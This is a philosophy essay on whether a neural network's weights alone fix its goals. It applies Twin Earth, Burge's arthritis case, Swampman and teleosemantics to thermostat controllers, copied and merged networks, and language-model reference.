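# Wide content: whether a neural network's internals alone fix what it wants

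## What it means to say that internals fix a goal

In the philosophy of mind, content externalism is the view that what a thought or desire is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history. Internalists hold that it depends only on what is inside the thinker, or at least that the content that matters for explaining behaviour does. The debate in its present form goes back to the 1970s and is still unresolved. *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate* (Gertler, 2012) cites a 2009 survey in which a bare majority of philosophers described themselves as externalists.

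The same question comes up for artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognisers. People who train a network often want to know what it is trying to achieve, and unlike people who study brains, they can open a file containing every number inside it. Internalists about networks hold that this file alone settles what the network is trying to achieve, while externalists hold that it does so only together with an environment, which somebody has to specify.

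### The parts of a trained network

A neural network is a large calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of arithmetic. The *architecture* is the layout of the calculation. The *weights* are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the network is in use. The *activations* are the values the network computes as it processes a particular input, so they change with every input. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) explains that a language model's reply depends on the weights, the context (the text the model is working from) and a random draw among the options those two leave open. Anything that persists into a new conversation when no context is carried over must therefore be in the weights.

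Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects the difference between weights and activations to an older distinction between standing and active mental states. A person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is a standing one, because they hold it even while asleep. In a network, the weights would encode standing beliefs and goals, and the activations would encode those that are active at the moment.

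Training sets the weights. In the first stage of training, a language model guesses the next word of a text, and the learning algorithm adjusts the weights that led to a wrong guess. Later stages often use a *reward function*, a numerical score for states or actions. Researchers also use this term for a function they write down to describe what an agent pursues, whether or not anyone trained the agent on that score. The score used in training stays outside the network. Training leaves the weights encoding a *policy*, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The *training environment* is the data, tasks and feedback that shaped the weights, and the *deployment environment* is the setting in which people later use the network.

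The *interface* is the set of connections that link the network's input and output numbers to things in the world, such as a camera at one end and a motor at the other. The network's arithmetic is the same whatever those connections lead to.

### Content and vehicle

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers who study the insides of networks sometimes use the word "feature" for something in the model, such as a neuron or a direction in the space of activations, and sometimes for something in the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle*, which is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, from the *content*, which is what that state is about. The content of a goal is the outcome that would satisfy it.

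Externalism about content leaves the vehicle where it is. A comparison from the philosopher Donald Davidson, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* uses, makes this clear: sunburn is on the skin, but it is sunburn only because the sun caused it, and identical damage from some other source would be something else. In the same way a pattern of activations can lie wholly inside a network while its content depends on what lies outside. (Some philosophers also hold that the vehicles themselves can extend beyond the body. That is a separate thesis, and one can accept either without the other.)

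*Narrow content* is content that any two internally identical systems must share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* gives the example of a penny, whose exact duplicate must have the same shape but need not be in the same pocket. Narrow content is like the penny's shape, while *wide content* is like its location, because it depends partly on surroundings or history. Many philosophers hold that the same state has both kinds of content, so the existence of wide content does not by itself show that there is no narrow content.

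### A claim about duplicates

To say that the internals fix the goal is to say that no two systems with the same internals differ in what they want. One pair of duplicates with different goals would refute the claim. Philosophers call this relation supervenience, which *Supervenience and Mind*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes as "no difference of one sort without differences of another sort".

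The claim is that systems with the same internals have the same goal. Systems with the same goal can still have different internals, since two networks can pursue one outcome by quite different calculations. The claim is also compatible with the environment having caused the internals, and everybody agrees that training data shaped the weights. The disagreement is over whether, once the weights exist, the network's surroundings also help determine its goal.

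Exact duplicates of neural networks are routine, unlike exact duplicates of people, because copying a file produces a second system with the same architecture and weights. Two copies of a chatbot will pursue different tasks if one user asks for a poem and another for a tax form, but their activations then differ because their inputs do. Internalists and externalists disagree about cases in which the copies have the same activations as well as the same weights.

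It is also hard to say where "internal" stops. Gertler argues that no way of drawing the line between internal and external properties sorts the familiar views correctly, and recommends that philosophers drop the dispute for better-defined questions. For networks, we can at least stipulate a line. If we draw it around the architecture and weights, the interface is outside. If we draw it around the network plus its sensors and motors, some pairs that looked like duplicates would no longer be duplicates. The internalist thesis would then be easier to defend, but it would no longer be about the architecture and weights alone.

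### One controller, several goals

The smallest useful example is a device with a single rule:

u = 0.5(20 − x)

Here x is the input number and u is the output number. The rule is the controller's whole policy, and 0.5 and 20 serve as its weights. Chalmers allows that even a thermostat plausibly has goals in a sense that doesn't require a conscious mind, and "goal" and "want" have only that sense here.

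Suppose the input is connected to a Celsius thermometer and the output to a heater that adds u to the reading at each step (and cools when u is negative). If the reading starts at 10, the controller puts out 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5, and the reading rises to 15. The controller then puts out 2.5, and the reading rises to 17.5. Each step halves the remaining gap, so after n steps the reading is 20 − 10 × 0.5ⁿ. The reading approaches 20 from any starting point. Anyone watching would say that the device aims at a room temperature of 20 °C.

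If the thermometer is instead marked in Fahrenheit, and the heater adds u to that reading, the numbers are still 10, 15, 17.5. But the room now approaches 20 °F, which is about −6.7 °C. With a pressure gauge and a pump, the same rule drives a tank towards a pressure of 20 units. These controllers follow the same rule, and if they start from the same reading, every number that passes through them is the same, so nobody could tell them apart from a complete log of their internals. Yet different outcomes would satisfy them, since no room can be at 20 °C and 20 °F at once. So if a goal is an outcome in the world, the controller's internals do not fix its goal.

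The example resembles one in *True Believers* (1981), where Dennett observed that a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other devices. A state of the thermostat is about this boiler only because somebody connected the thermostat to it.

An internalist can reply that all the copies have the same goal, which is that the input number be 20. That goal is narrow because every duplicate has it, and the copies differ only in what happens in the world when it is met. This description is coherent and may be the right one for some purposes. But it oddly implies that, in a cold room, holding a candle under the thermometer would completely satisfy the controller's goal. And anyone who wants to know what will happen to the room still has to look at the interface.

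Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue for the externalist side using a mouse instead of a thermostat. The mouse has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They still count cheese as its goal, and conclude that the environment partly defines a goal. An internalist can reply, as with the thermostat, that perhaps the mouse wants yellow things and just happens to get cheese.

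A one-line controller is the easiest case for an externalist, but Dennett thought richer systems were different. If a thermostat also had eyes, some knowledge of geography, a choice of fuels and the job of buying them, it would be harder to find anything else it could control without rebuilding it. He thought that with enough such additions, the system's organisation determines a single interpretation "practically (but never in principle)". The one-line controller can't show how close a large network is to that point.

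### The reversed connection

If we reverse only the output connection in the Celsius thermometer example, the heater subtracts u from the reading instead of adding it, but the rule inside stays the same.

| Step | Reading, normal connection | Reading, reversed connection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 17.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 18.75 | −13.75 |

The gap now grows by half at every step, so after n steps the reading is 20 − 10 × 1.5ⁿ. A reading that starts above 20 also moves away from it, going from 22 to 23 and then 24.5, for example. The reading stays constant only if it starts at exactly 20.

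Does this device want to get away from 20, or does it want 20 and fail?

The reversed device's behaviour favours the first answer. MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure, which Rajcic and Søgaard examine at length, of how strongly a system is directed at a goal. It depends on how well we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it is optimising for that goal. The hypothesis that the device flees 20 predicts its behaviour fairly well. But Rajcic and Søgaard also insist on the difference between having a goal and being able to reach it. A mouse that wants cheese may wander through a maze with no cheese just as an indifferent mouse would. Similarly, the device's failure to reach 20 does not prove that it doesn't want to.

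There are also reasons to say that a miswired controller "wants 20 and fails". Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, describes a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state means that a certain number is in register 17. In one defective unit, that state plays some other role. Lewis holds that the state still means what it generally means in calculators of that model. By that standard, one miswired controller from a line of ordinary thermostats wants 20 like the rest. If half the line came out reversed, the standard would give no clear answer, and Lewis accepts that some such cases are indeterminate.

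A system's history can also fix its goal. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes up, for language models, an account on which an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped create or reinforce the behaviour in the past. On this account, if an engineer tuned the controller on a normal heater, reaching 20 counts as success and the reversed device is failing. If the engineer instead tuned it on the reversed heater to drive rooms away from 20, the device is working, even though the numbers in the rule could be the same.

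If the internals fix the goal, the normal and reversed devices must have the same goal, since both contain the same rule. The 20 in the formula looks like a target largely because the reader assumes that a positive output pushes the reading up, but the interface determines the direction of the push. A good theory of content may still give a reason to call 20 the target in both devices, but the example alone doesn't settle whether it is.

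### Fixing a goal and finding it out

So far the question has been what *makes it the case* that a system has a certain goal. How anybody could *discover* the goal is a different question, but the two are easy to confuse because philosophers often pose the first in the language of the second. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes and desires. Lewis then explains that his real question is "how do the facts determine these facts?", rather than how anyone would find them out in real life. The all-knowing interpreter is a way of dramatising that question, as *Radical interpretation and decision theory* also stresses.

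Lewis assumes that two Karls alike in all those physical facts could not differ in what they want. The facts include Karl's history, the forces he exerts on his surroundings, and the light and sound that reach him from them, so the assumption does not amount to internalism, and an externalist can accept it.

Whether a system's internals fix its goal is a separate question from whether anyone can discover that goal. The controller's internals do not fix its goal in the world, but we can see how it is connected by looking at the thermometer and the heater. A network's weights, on the other hand, might fix its goal completely even though nobody knows how to read the goal from them. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then used a classifier to try to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance,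 and they conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. They may be right, but failing to read a goal from the weights is weak evidence that it is not there, and they concede that the classifier's limits could also explain the result.

A probe's success needs the same careful interpretation. Suppose someone trains a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a labelled feature from a network's activations, to detect whether the room is below 20 °C. On the Celsius controller, the room is below 20 °C whenever u is positive, so the probe is never wrong. If we connect the same controller and probe to the Fahrenheit thermometer in a room at 10 °C, the input is 50, u is −15, and the probe wrongly classifies the room as above 20 °C. The probe was trained on labels from the first room, so its accuracy depended on the controller's connection to that room.

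### What an inspector would need

This puzzle matters beyond thermostats because many people plan to check the goals of powerful AI systems by looking inside them. Williams and colleagues describe the hope that interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, will catch unsafe processing that outward behaviour does not reveal. Chalmers notes that reading goals is especially important, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal, though the concept of war is active in both. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) goes further and argues that nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model optimises for.

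Suppose that is right, and inspection is necessary. Whether it could also be enough depends on what fixes a goal. If the internals do, a sufficiently skilled inspector could examine the weights once, before release, and learn the standing goals of every copy, wherever it runs. If they do not, inspecting the weights can show at most what the network pursues when it is connected in a particular way to a particular kind of environment. A change of deployment could then change the network's goals without changing its weights, so the inspector would have to say which environment the conclusion assumes. Chalmers similarly counts relevant environmental facts among the things an interpreter may need. In the same way, a proof that the controller brings a room to 20 °C needs a premise about which way round the heater is connected.

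## Thought experiments about exact duplicates

The arguments that made externalism popular among philosophers describe two people who are alike on the inside but whose surroundings differ in one way. Because these arguments are about people, an internalist can't reply that the subject is too simple to want anything in particular, as they can with a thermostat.

### Twin Earth

The best known of these arguments comes from Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Putnam attacked two assumptions that he found in nearly all earlier work on meaning. The first was that understanding a word is just being in a certain psychological state, one that doesn't presuppose that anything exists besides the person in it. The second was that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word applies to. Together they imply that two people in the same psychological state must use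 a word for the same things.

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is like Earth in almost every way. The liquid in its lakes and rain looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and people there call it "water", but it consists of a different compound with a long formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. The year is 1750, and nobody on either planet has the chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth. His counterpart, Twin Oscar, matches him in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. The argument then runs:

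1. In 1750 Oscar and Twin Oscar are in the same psychological state, counting only what is inside them.
2. Oscar's word "water" applies to H₂O and not to XYZ.
3. Twin Oscar's word "water" applies to XYZ and not to H₂O.
4. So what is inside a speaker does not settle what the speaker's words apply to.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The natural one to reject is the claim that Oscar's word already excluded XYZ in 1750, when no speaker could have noticed the difference. Putnam defends this claim by looking at how people explain such words. Someone who points at a glass and says "this liquid is called water" conveys that water is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided that the glass holds what other speakers usually call water. It may take a great deal of research to find out whether two samples are the same liquid. An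 English speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would therefore have made a mistake, and a chemist who corrected it a century later would not have changed the meaning of the word.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* reports two early objections to this conclusion. Eddy Zemach held that pointing at a glass of water in 1750 could not have singled out H₂O, and that Putnam merely stipulated that it did. D. H. Mellor added that people choose their specimens to fit what they already know, so the specimens can hardly fix how the word is used. If they are right, "water" may have applied to both liquids on both planets, in which case the twins meant the same thing.

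A human body is mostly water, so Twin Oscar's would contain XYZ and could not be a molecule-for-molecule copy of Oscar's. Putnam remarks that the stories don't depend on exact copies, and some of the other examples avoid the problem. On a Twin Earth where "aluminium" is the name for molybdenum, and where people make their pans from it, an ordinary speaker might not differ inside at all from one on Earth, although a metallurgist on either planet could easily tell the metals apart. Putnam also reports being unable to tell an elm from a beech and having the same concept of both, yet when Putnam says "elm", the word applies only to elms. The problem with water doesn't arise for neural networks, because their weights can be copied exactly.

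### A patient with arthritis

Putnam's argument was about words, but Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon pointed out that it extends to thoughts. In *Individualism and the mental* (1979), Burge gave an example in which only the linguistic community differs.

The thought experiment begins with a man who has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He believes correctly that he has had it for years in his wrists and fingers, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. He also believes that it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. He gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

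Burge next imagines the same man living in a different community. From birth to the moment he speaks to the doctor, his body goes through the same physical events. He hears and makes the same sounds at the same times, and has the same pains and dispositions to behave. But doctors and dictionaries in this community use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh.

In this second situation, Burge argues, the man has no beliefs about arthritis. No word that he knows means arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. So his beliefs differ from those he has in the first situation, although nothing inside him does. (It is convenient to follow the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy and call the man Bert in the first situation and Ernie in the second.)

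Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal object that Bert never had the concept of arthritis. They think that someone who believes arthritis can occur in a thigh has a different concept, which we might call *tharthritis*, and that Ernie has it too. Crane argues that the two men share this concept because they have all the same dispositions to behave. Burge grants that a person who half-understands a concept also has some other content that roughly captures what they do understand, and the critics see little reason to credit Bert with thoughts about arthritis as well.

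One reason is that Bert accepts the correction instead of telling the doctor that he was using the word in his own way. He behaves like someone who was trying to talk about arthritis and got it wrong. Ernie would also have accepted this correction from a doctor, but no competent doctor in his community would make it.

### What would satisfy the twin

In *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, Frances Egan states Burge's conclusion for desires as well as beliefs. The test is to ask which outcome would satisfy each twin.

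Oscar wants a glass of water. If his wish has the same content as the words he would use to express it, and Putnam is right about those words, then only H₂O can fulfill his wish and only XYZ can fulfill Twin Oscar's. On this view, if somebody secretly swapped their glasses, both men would quench their thirst without getting what they wanted.

That sounds strained, and an example in David Papineau's *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* (2001) helps explain why. A traveller dying of thirst in an alien desert comes to a pool of XYZ. Nobody would turn it down as an answer to a prayer for water. A thirsty person's wish may just be for something that tastes like water and quenches thirst, in which case the twins' wishes have the same content even if their words do not.

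The externalist verdict is much easier to accept for other desires. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Ruth Millikan imagines that somebody secretly takes Putnam to Twin Earth to replace Twin Putnam. If he then wants to see his wife, the woman who greets him will seem to be her, and he will be content. But she is someone else, so it is natural to say that he has not got what he wanted.

In the arthritis case, Bert wants not to have arthritis in his thigh. He has never had it there, so this wish was satisfied before he saw the doctor. Ernie's corresponding wish is about a wider class of ailments. He does have one of these in his thigh, so his wish stays unsatisfied until some treatment works. Both men also share the wish for the pain to stop.

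### Two copies of one network

Suppose a household robot on Earth runs on a trained network, and its job is to keep a tank full of water. A robot on Twin Earth has the same job, and training with matching camera images and sensor readings has given its network identical weights. If the argument carries over, the Earth robot's goal is a tank full of H₂O and the Twin Earth robot's goal is a tank full of XYZ.

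While each robot stays at home, filling its tank from the local tap, the difference does not show in its behaviour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor and McGinn turned this into an objection to externalism. They argue that psychologists explain the behaviour of twins by the same causes, so the difference between their surroundings looks irrelevant to psychology. Burge and others reply that there are still good reasons to classify thoughts by what they are about, and some externalists add that our relations to those things can affect behaviour indirectly. Fodor and McGinn seem to be right about predicting what each robot will do next, since its weights, its inputs and any random draw determine that, but whether the robot has succeeded also depends on its surroundings.

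If we ship the Earth robot to Twin Earth, it will fill its tank with XYZ, just as the local robot does. On the externalist view, the local robot succeeds and the visitor fails, at least at first. Burge holds that contents change only gradually after a sudden move, and theories of representation differ on how and when. The robots would behave differently only if something let them compare samples. Suppose each has a rule to pour away any liquid that differs from a reference sample at its home factory. The visitor gets a message that the liquids differ and empties its tank, while the local robot gets no such message. But the message makes their inputs different, so they are no longer strict duplicates.

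Asking the robots what they want wouldn't help either. Paul Boghossian argued that a person whom kidnappers had slowly moved between the planets could not tell by introspection whether their thoughts were about water or its twin. Burge answers that a thought about one's own thought inherits that thought's content, so "I want water" is true on either planet. That may save self-knowledge, but the two robots would still give identical reports, so an inspector could not use the reports to tell which robot wants water and which wants its twin.

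Few AI systems have goals about the chemistry of liquids, but Burge says that the argument works as well with words for artefacts, colours, social roles and actions as it does with words for natural kinds. Suppose two companies each instruct a copy of the same model to maximise the number of resolved complaints. One company counts a complaint as resolved when the customer agrees that it is, and the other when an employee closes the file. If neither definition appears in the text that the copies receive, they could have the same activations all day, although different outcomes would satisfy the instruction. Names provide a simpler example, since two copies told to manage "Anna's calendar" may serve two different Annas. It is harder to construct a twin for a goal like proving a certain theorem, but even there the symbols have to stand for something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The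 Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point out that the truth table for "and" equally well describes a circuit whose two values are high and low voltage, or bright and dim.

An internalist can repeat Crane's objection here and say that both copies have a private notion of a resolved complaint. Bert's reaction to his doctor suggests a test. If the model is shown the company's definition and counts its past successes again by that definition, it is behaving as Bert did, and the definition was arguably its target all along. If it keeps counting in its old way, the private notion is the better description. The test would show whether Burge's argument applies to the model, but not which company a copy belongs to, since both copies would give the same result.

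### Whether a language model's words refer

Unlike the robots, which had cameras, a language model that has only processed text has had no direct contact with water, so it seems to be in a worse position. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained on linguistic form alone cannot learn meaning. Externalists can reply that Oscar's word "water" gets its reference from facts Oscar does not know.

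Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, develop this reply with a contrast. Ants walking through sand happen to trace the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A logic student called Luke texts the same sentence after reading it in a very short article, his only source on Peano. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved incompleteness. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of it traces back to Peano. His knowledge and experience don't explain the reference, since he has no true beliefs of any substance about Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel.

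A language model's training text has the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the important question is whether the model belongs to the community. They leave that question open, but try to make membership plausible with the case of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and somehow learns to hold conversations on it. They expect most people would say that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano.

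Their account makes it possible to construct Twin Earth for language models. Suppose one model trains on everything that people on Earth had written by 1750, and another on everything written on Twin Earth. The texts match letter for letter, so with the same random settings the two training runs produce the same file. Yet the word "water" has a different history in each, and if history fixes reference, it refers to different liquids in the output of the two models. (Modern texts would not do, because the chemistry books would differ.)

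In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Gary Ostertag replies that history alone cannot fix reference, because it cannot explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Every event in the word's history that involved H₂O also involved oxygen. Deferring to chemists does not obviously help, since they use "water" for slightly different things in different kinds of work. Mandelkern and Linzen draw on Saul Kripke's account, which also requires each speaker to *intend* to use a name as the person they learned it from did. Ostertag accepts that if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't need them, nothing in principle prevents their words from referring. This is a good objection to using history by itself, but it applies equally to Luke and to a language model.

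Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that what a word means depends partly on the speaker's intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. Suppose a woman sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to mean that, but what she said is still false, so her intention must help to determine what her word meant. They argue that a language model only processes statistics about tokens (the fragments of text that it takes in and puts out), so it has nothing that could play this role. In support, they say that a model has a single vector for the name "Muhammad", although millions of people have that name. That is true only where the text enters the network. In later layers the activations for a name vary with the text around it, and variation of this sort could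 distinguish one Muhammad from another.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) separate what a model's words refer to from what the model wants, two questions that others often treat as one. The word "Shakespeare" in a photocopied biography refers to the poet, but nobody thinks that the photocopier refers to anyone or has any desires. They show that even entirely new sentences can get their meaning in this derivative way. So a model's words could refer without the model wanting anything, and the dispute about words settles less about goals than it may seem to.

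If externalism is right and a model has goals at all, the fact that it has never touched water is no reason to deny that it can have goals about water. Lederman and Mahowald also find some evidence that models have desires. Models can apparently make up new names for new things, and such a name can't have inherited its reference from the training data. They argue that the simplest explanation is that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, provided that a system has these whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a different worry, that externalism makes reference look too thin, as if it were only a chain from a token back through the training data to a person and then an object.

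### Swampman

Twin Oscar has a different history from Oscar, but in 1987 Donald Davidson described a duplicate with no history at all. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles.

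In a passage that Millikan quotes, Davidson wrote that the replica "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". He held that its noises mean nothing and that it has no thoughts. Millikan had told a similar story in 1984 about a chance double of the reader, and had claimed that the double would have no beliefs, fears or hopes.

Most people's first reaction is that Swampman does want things. This is a problem for historical theories, on which a state's content depends on what evolution, learning or training selected it to do. (Philosophers call the main family of these theories *teleosemantics*.) Nothing selected Swampman's states for anything, so these theories imply that he wants nothing, even as he climbs out of the swamp and looks for somewhere dry to sit. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, defends a historical theory but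 acknowledges the difficulty. He grants that there may be doubts about whether his own swamp duplicate could think about his wife, whom the duplicate has never met, but says it would be odd to deny that it can represent the wetness of the water it is standing in and the attractions of the bank.

Someone who credits Swampman with a desire for the dry bank gives up the claim that desires need a history. They can still be an externalist and hold that desires depend on surroundings, since the bank is there in front of him.

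### Replies to Swampman

Davidson and Millikan accept that Swampman has no thoughts. Millikan argues from what makes a group a scientific kind. Students can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog, because frogs get their genes by copying from a common stock. Humans form a kind in the same way. Swampman closely resembles Davidson, but no such copying connects him to other humans, so psychology does not apply to him. Nothing in him has a function, so nothing in him can malfunction, and Millikan holds that a brain must be able to malfunction in order to think.

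A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked Papineau whether this reply made it all right to kill Swamppeople and eat them. Papineau agreed that this would clearly be wrong, and worked out a different defence based on a comparison with the claim that water is H₂O. Everyday thought identifies water by its role as the colourless, tasteless, drinkable liquid, and chemistry discovers what fills that role in the actual world. The fact that XYZ might have filled it is no objection to chemistry. Similarly, everyday thought identifies beliefs and desires by their role, and the historical theory is a claim about which states actually fill it. Swampman is imaginary, so he is no more of a threat to the theory than XYZ is to chemistry. And since we care morally about the role, we can still say that it would be wrong to eat him.

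Peter Schulte argues that the comparison with water fails. Water's composition explains why it is colourless and drinkable, whereas Swampman's states do everything that Davidson's did without any history, so history can't explain the role they play. Papineau answers that the nature of a kind can consist in something historical and relational, though he also says that history adds little to our understanding of how representation works today. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, also argues that calling Swampman fictitious does not save teleosemantics.

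Nicholas Shea takes a middle position. He accepts that Swampman has no settled content when he first appears, but argues that Swampman acquires it as he interacts with his environment, learns from feedback and settles into successful patterns of behaviour. So selection doesn't have to be biological. Landau and Keren (2026) apply this position to AI models in *The Concept of Representation in ML* and conclude that a network's lack of an evolutionary past need not stop it from representing things.

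Abram Demski, in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, treats the matter as a choice between two meanings of "optimised". Something is *historically* optimised if some process in its past optimised it. A language model qualifies, because gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) optimised the model, people optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised people. Something is *structurally* optimised if assuming that it serves a purpose predicts its features well, wherever it came from. Swampman is optimised only in the structural sense. But somewhere in the universe, the atoms of a gas spell out "1+1=2" for an instant, and if we choose the structural sense, we would have to say that this means something. In a comment on the post, one reader suggests that we can avoid this conclusion because nothing in the gas produces or uses the pattern, while Swampman has working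 parts that do both.

### Weights that nobody trained

A chance duplicate of a large network is as fanciful as Swampman. Even a fairly small model, with a billion 16-bit weights, contains 16 billion bits. The chance that a random-number generator would match them all is one in 2^(16 billion), a number with about 4.8 billion digits.

Random duplicates of small systems are easy to produce. Suppose we generate temperature controllers like u = 0.5(20 − x) by choosing the first number at random from 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and the second from the whole numbers from 1 to 100. This exact controller will turn up about once in a thousand tries, so a laptop could produce hundreds of copies in a minute. Papineau admits that the existence of many *real* Swamppeople would refute a historical theory, so the comparison with water does not protect the theory here. A defender of the theory has to say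 either that the randomly generated controllers have no goals or that no controller this simple has any.

The table shows what the two meanings of "optimised" imply for controllers with different origins. Each controller is connected to a Celsius thermometer and a normally working heater.

| Where the numbers came from | Rule | Goal if history decides | Goal if structure decides |
|---|---|---|---|
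| An engineer tuned them on this kind of heater | 0.5(20 − x) | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Someone copied the tuned file | 0.5(20 − x) | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| A random-number generator produced them | 0.5(20 − x) | None | 20 °C |
| Someone averaged a 20 °C and a 30 °C controller | 0.5(25 − x) | Unclear | 25 °C |
| An engineer changed 20 to 22 on purpose | 0.5(22 − x) | 22 °C | 22 °C |
| An engineer typed 22 by mistake | 0.5(22 − x) | Probably still 20 °C | 22 °C |

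On the historical view, the copy has a goal and the random duplicate doesn't, even though they contain the same numbers, because only the copy's numbers depend on the original's. If the engineer had tuned the original to 18, the copy would also be set to 18, but the random controller would still be set to 20. Lederman and Mahowald use this kind of dependence to explain why photocopies have meaning. It doesn't require anybody's intention. If a page of a biography falls out of its binding and lands in a malfunctioning photocopier, the name on the resulting sheet still refers to Shakespeare. In Millikan's account, copying also connects one frog with another, and she remarks that even a person tomorrow is "a sort of copy" of the person today. Copies of a chatbot on a thousand servers therefore all inherit the history of one training run. If Swampman had come from a machine that scanned Davidson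 and rebuilt him, he would have inherited a history too, and the case against him would be much weaker.

Merging is a harder case. Engineers sometimes combine two trained networks by averaging their weights. In the table, the result heads for 25 °C, a temperature nobody aimed at. Its weights come from trained controllers, but the combination has no history of success. Lederman and Mahowald discuss a similar case in text. A program that picks single words at random from old books produces words that refer, but even if they happen to line up as "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the string means nothing, because the words are in that order only by chance. A program that takes an existing sentence and replaces only the name does produce a meaningful sentence, because it reliably preserves the original's structure. By analogy, a merged network would inherit goals to the extent that merging reliably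 preserves whatever made the originals work. In practice, engineers usually test a merged network and keep it only if it does well, which is itself a kind of selection. On the historical view, the network can then have a goal, but which goal it has depends on the test.

The closest case in the literature to editing a network by hand is the brain implant that Papineau borrows from David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson. An implant that a technician designed to restore a patient's beliefs has a kind of history, through the technician's own beliefs and desires, but a "Swampimplant", which forms overnight by chance from stray molecules, has no history. A deliberate edit to a network is like the designed implant. A typing error is less clear, but the historical view probably implies that a controller with 22 typed by mistake instead of 20 still has the goal of 20 °C and is failing to reach it.

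On Shea's view, Swampman acquires content because he learns. A chance-made network with fixed weights can't learn in that way, although its activations and any notes it keeps change as it works through a long task. Demski suggests that Swampman's brain could itself be the optimiser, improving his thoughts as he looks around. A network that corrects its own plans during a task might be an optimiser in the same sense, but the controller never could be.

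Patients would not care which implant they received, as long as it worked, and people would have the same attitude to dangerous software. If a random process produced the exact weights of a network that steals passwords, the resulting network would still steal passwords, even though the historical view would imply that it doesn't want them.

### How much the judgements are worth

All of these arguments rest on judgements about imaginary cases. Only a bare majority of philosophers in the 2009 survey called themselves externalists, so the judgements have not persuaded everybody. The survey is not independent evidence either, since many of the respondents will have learned about the subject through Twin Earth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that experimenters who tried such thought experiments on people found that intuitions differed. Edouard Machery and colleagues concluded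 in 2009 that intuitions about cases do not settle which theory of reference is correct.

It is also hard to justify trusting only some of these judgements. Gregory McCulloch complained that externalists rely on Twin Earth but dismiss equally fictional cases as irrelevant when they challenge externalism. The same complaint would apply to anyone who accepts a historical theory because of Twin Earth and then dismisses Swampman as science fiction. Papineau avoids it, since he uses XYZ only as a comparison. The common judgements about Twin Earth and Swampman are also compatible, because someone can hold that a history is necessary for thinking about a particular woman or a particular liquid, but not for wanting to get out of the wet.

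Millikan raises the possibility that some of these disputes are merely verbal. In a story she takes from William James, some campers walk round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps turning to face them, and they argue about whether they have gone round the squirrel. They have in one sense but not in another, and the two senses usually go together. Similarly, thoughts about a wife usually go together with an evolutionary past, a personal history with her, a certain wiring in the brain and a way of responding to her. When one of these is missing, ordinary usage may not determine whether something counts as a thought about her. Millikan thinks the question about Swampman is not merely verbal, because the sciences need kinds that support predictions.

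In people these features almost always occur together, so we have little practice judging the exceptions. Developers routinely separate them in networks by copying, averaging or editing weights, or by connecting them to new equipment. These cases actually happen, so a theory of what networks want must account for them.

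## What different theories of representation say a moved machine wants

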